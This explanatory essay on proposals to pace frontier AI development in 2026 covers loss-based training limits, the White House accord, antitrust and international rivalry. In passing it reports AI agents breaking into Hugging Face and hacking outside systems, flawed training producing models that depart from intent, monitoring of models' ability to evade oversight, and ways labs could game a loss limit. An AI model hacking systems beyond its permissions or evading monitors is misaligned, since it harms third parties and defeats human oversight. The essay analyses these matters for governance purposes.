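In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

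Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about how dangerous AI might behave. Current models do reveal this, so he believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two.

His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
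- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He notes that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step doesn't slow anyone down, but it makes the second more practical. Labs would otherwise have to guess whether their rivals are keeping to a limit, and an evaluator inside each lab could tell them. In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without people in control), and pacing. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

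Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, which matters because a real limit could protect the leader from rivals that would otherwise catch up. Gan's model leaves out this effect because its labs start level, so a common rule doesn't change their odds of winning. The effect is a reason to let someone other than the leader write the rule, but it isn't much of an argument against having one, and Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, both competitors, responded favourably.

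### What should a limit measure?

The most obvious limit is on the compute a lab uses to train a model, since outsiders can see data centres more easily than algorithms. But efficiency gains weaken such a limit. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same results by two-thirds each year. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, a lab could then train a model next year that would have taken 3 × 10^26 this year, and the year after, one that would have taken 9 × 10^26. To keep capabilities where they are, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and would need to know how fast algorithms were improving.

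This has already happened to some extent. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations each, and in many cases far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and a rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would have missed them.

Gan's common rule, which limits the share of compute that goes to research, has a similar weakness. In the model, the pace of progress is proportional to research productivity times the square root of research compute. If AI tools doubled that productivity, a lab could use the same share and advance twice as fast. The limit would have to fall to a quarter of its previous level to keep the old pace.

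Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a measure that counts efficiency gains wherever they come from. He wants labs to adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Labs would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as, he suggests, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who prefers such limits to a limit on compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

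Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on its test data, and expects current auditing methods to get worse at the same time. If a model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the published figure is an average over many tokens. An average of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

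Developers can reach a fixed limit quickly when research speeds up. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.05 below its current loss in less than four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

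Labs also can't simply compare their published loss figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if two equally good models have a total loss of 70 on a passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, and the one that splits it into 140 has a loss of 0.50. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would mostly solve this.

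### How labs could get round a loss limit

In Anthropic's reply of 4 December 2026, Kaplan welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

One problem with a loss limit is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

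Another is that a lab can make its loss look worse without making its model weaker, for instance by changing how it trains the model. Kaplan thinks the lab would give up almost nothing by doing this. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario behind Gan's calibration, gives a deliberately silly example. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every word with a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training.

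Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. So a limit could slow one kind of progress and leave a lab with more dangerous models. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that, according to Anthropic's reply, labs could also use the time to find better ways to train.

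Those improvements would still be available when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang. Suppose a limit lasts 12 months, but a lab keeps doing research and finds improvements worth 6 months of progress at its old pace. Once the limit ends, the lab can use them all almost immediately, so the limit has delayed it by only about 6 months. Someone could also steal the improvements before the limit ends. Other limits have a similar problem, since a lab that moves chips from capability research to other work can move them back.

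Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal. A temporary delay still gives safety researchers more time, and labs could amend a weak standard once it was in place. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research into better algorithms. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems better than relying on any single number, because a trick that raises a model's loss wouldn't hide its performance on real work. But some of these measures are harder to agree on, and each lab has an interest in a definition that suits its own models.

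### The White House accord

The latest joint commitment by leading American companies limits none of these things. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits that the accord asks of each company. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

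The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. The text has no penalties and doesn't mention how fast companies develop AI, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race. Each lab can still choose its own research share, so it gains as much as before from speeding up, and the hurdle stays at 8.3%. Audits could lead labs to do more safety work or make that work more productive, but in the model labs then race faster and lose part of the benefit. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

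Supporters see the accord as a way to earn trust without slowing down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that trust and innovation don't conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar point about public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

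Huang's argument is reasonable for failures that customers notice, since a company that loses their trust loses their business. It is weaker for the hazard externality. The better case for the accord is that it could improve oversight even if it doesn't affect speed. Gan's model doesn't measure how well monitoring works. According to Basu, The New York Times revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and a board committee might have made those warnings harder to dismiss.

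The same auditors could later check compliance with a speed limit, so the accord might lead to a common rule. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". It could also make such a rule less likely if politicians conclude that the companies have already solved the problem.

### Legal powers and antitrust

In Gan's model, labs are tempted to race as well as forced to, so a limit on speed would hold only if someone enforced it.

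As of early December 2026, American law gives no regulator this power. The strongest proposal on speed is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

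These provisions would change different parts of a lab's decision. A limit on capability growth would bind every lab, so none would lose ground by obeying it. Liability would make a lab count more of the harm it does to others, but would leave the contest in place. That corresponds to the third row of the first table, where the chance of disaster falls by more than half but labs still go much faster than under a common rule. (Gan counts only harm to other labs, while the draft concerns third parties in general.)

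Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which is as long as the whole race takes in Gan's scenario.

Labs could act sooner by agreeing among themselves, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

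The subscribers' complaint makes some economic sense. Gan's common rule is, by definition, the pace that maximises the labs' combined payoff, which a cartel would also choose. It makes a disaster much less likely, but customers wait longer for better products, and the model leaves out the harm to them from the delay. Gan therefore recommends distinguishing agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

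Critics suspect the industry's motives for requesting an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse". In a November survey of antitrust experts by the US Chamber of Commerce, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Existing US rules already leave some room for companies to cooperate, because the Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against any harm to competition.

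Guidance might be enough to let labs share test methods or report incidents to each other. It seems much less likely to protect an agreement to delay better models. A legal limit would avoid this problem, since labs could obey it without an agreement among themselves.

### Would foreign rivals carry on?

An American law can't bind developers abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised this objection in remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

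In a version of Gan's calculation, a common rule binds two of the three labs, while the third, in another country, stays at a 50% research share. By the model's equations, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to about 40%, which is roughly half the benefit of a rule that binds all three. But the third lab then wins the prize about 96% of the time. A government might accept this if it cares mainly about avoiding a disaster, but not if it cares mainly about who leads.

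Amodei replies that the United States can use part of its lead. He wants democratic countries to coordinate first, and to keep export controls on AI technology while seeking an agreement with China. He welcomes the creation of a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is much weaker than a shared limit.

A larger lead allows a longer slowdown. If American labs were 9 months ahead and slowed to half their old pace, a foreign rival moving at the old pace would catch up after 18 months. That could be enough for some of the safety work Amodei has in mind, but the slowdown couldn't continue indefinitely without an agreement. If the rival depends partly on copying American advances, slowing those advances would slow the rival too, and the lead would last longer.

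Bessent's argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If moving too fast causes a disaster that harms everyone, beating China won't protect the United States. This gives both countries a reason to agree on limits, though they may not trust each other enough to do so. Amodei acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

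### Publishing every finding

Immediate publication would remove the reward for getting ahead, without anyone setting a limit. In Gan's model, if all three labs publish their capability findings immediately, they work from the same frontier. A discovery then brings every lab equally closer to finishing, so each still has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When labs work separately, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When the three labs share a frontier, extra research by one brings the finish forward by only a third as much as the same increase at all three would. It also adds a third as much danger, which the lab counts in full because it would face all of it. The benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, so the lab chooses the pace that the common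 rule would set. Removing the contest alone would leave the hurdle at 0.75%, but publication lowers it to 0.25%.

This result is probably the hardest to reproduce in practice. If labs publish three months late, one can stay up to three months ahead, which in the model raises its chance of winning from 33% to about 38%. A year's head start would bring a much larger reward, but even this one favours speed. A lab could also keep its best ideas to itself, and an auditor would struggle to prove that a finding was missing. If any lab did this, the others would have a reason to do the same.

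Publication could worsen the problem of foreign rivals, who could read the findings without publishing their own. Gan suggests that publishing only to domestic labs would require restricting foreign access, which would be difficult with so many people knowing the results. Criminals could also use some of the findings. The model also leaves out the cost of research. A real lab that had to give away every discovery might let its rivals pay for the work, which would slow capabilities, but it might also lose the investors who fund its safety research.

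Labs have so far published measurements of their progress rather than the methods behind it. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer view of where the company stood, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Loss curves don't give a slower lab the means to catch up, though. If two labs learn from them that they are almost level, both could race harder, as happens in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues when small leads are decisive.
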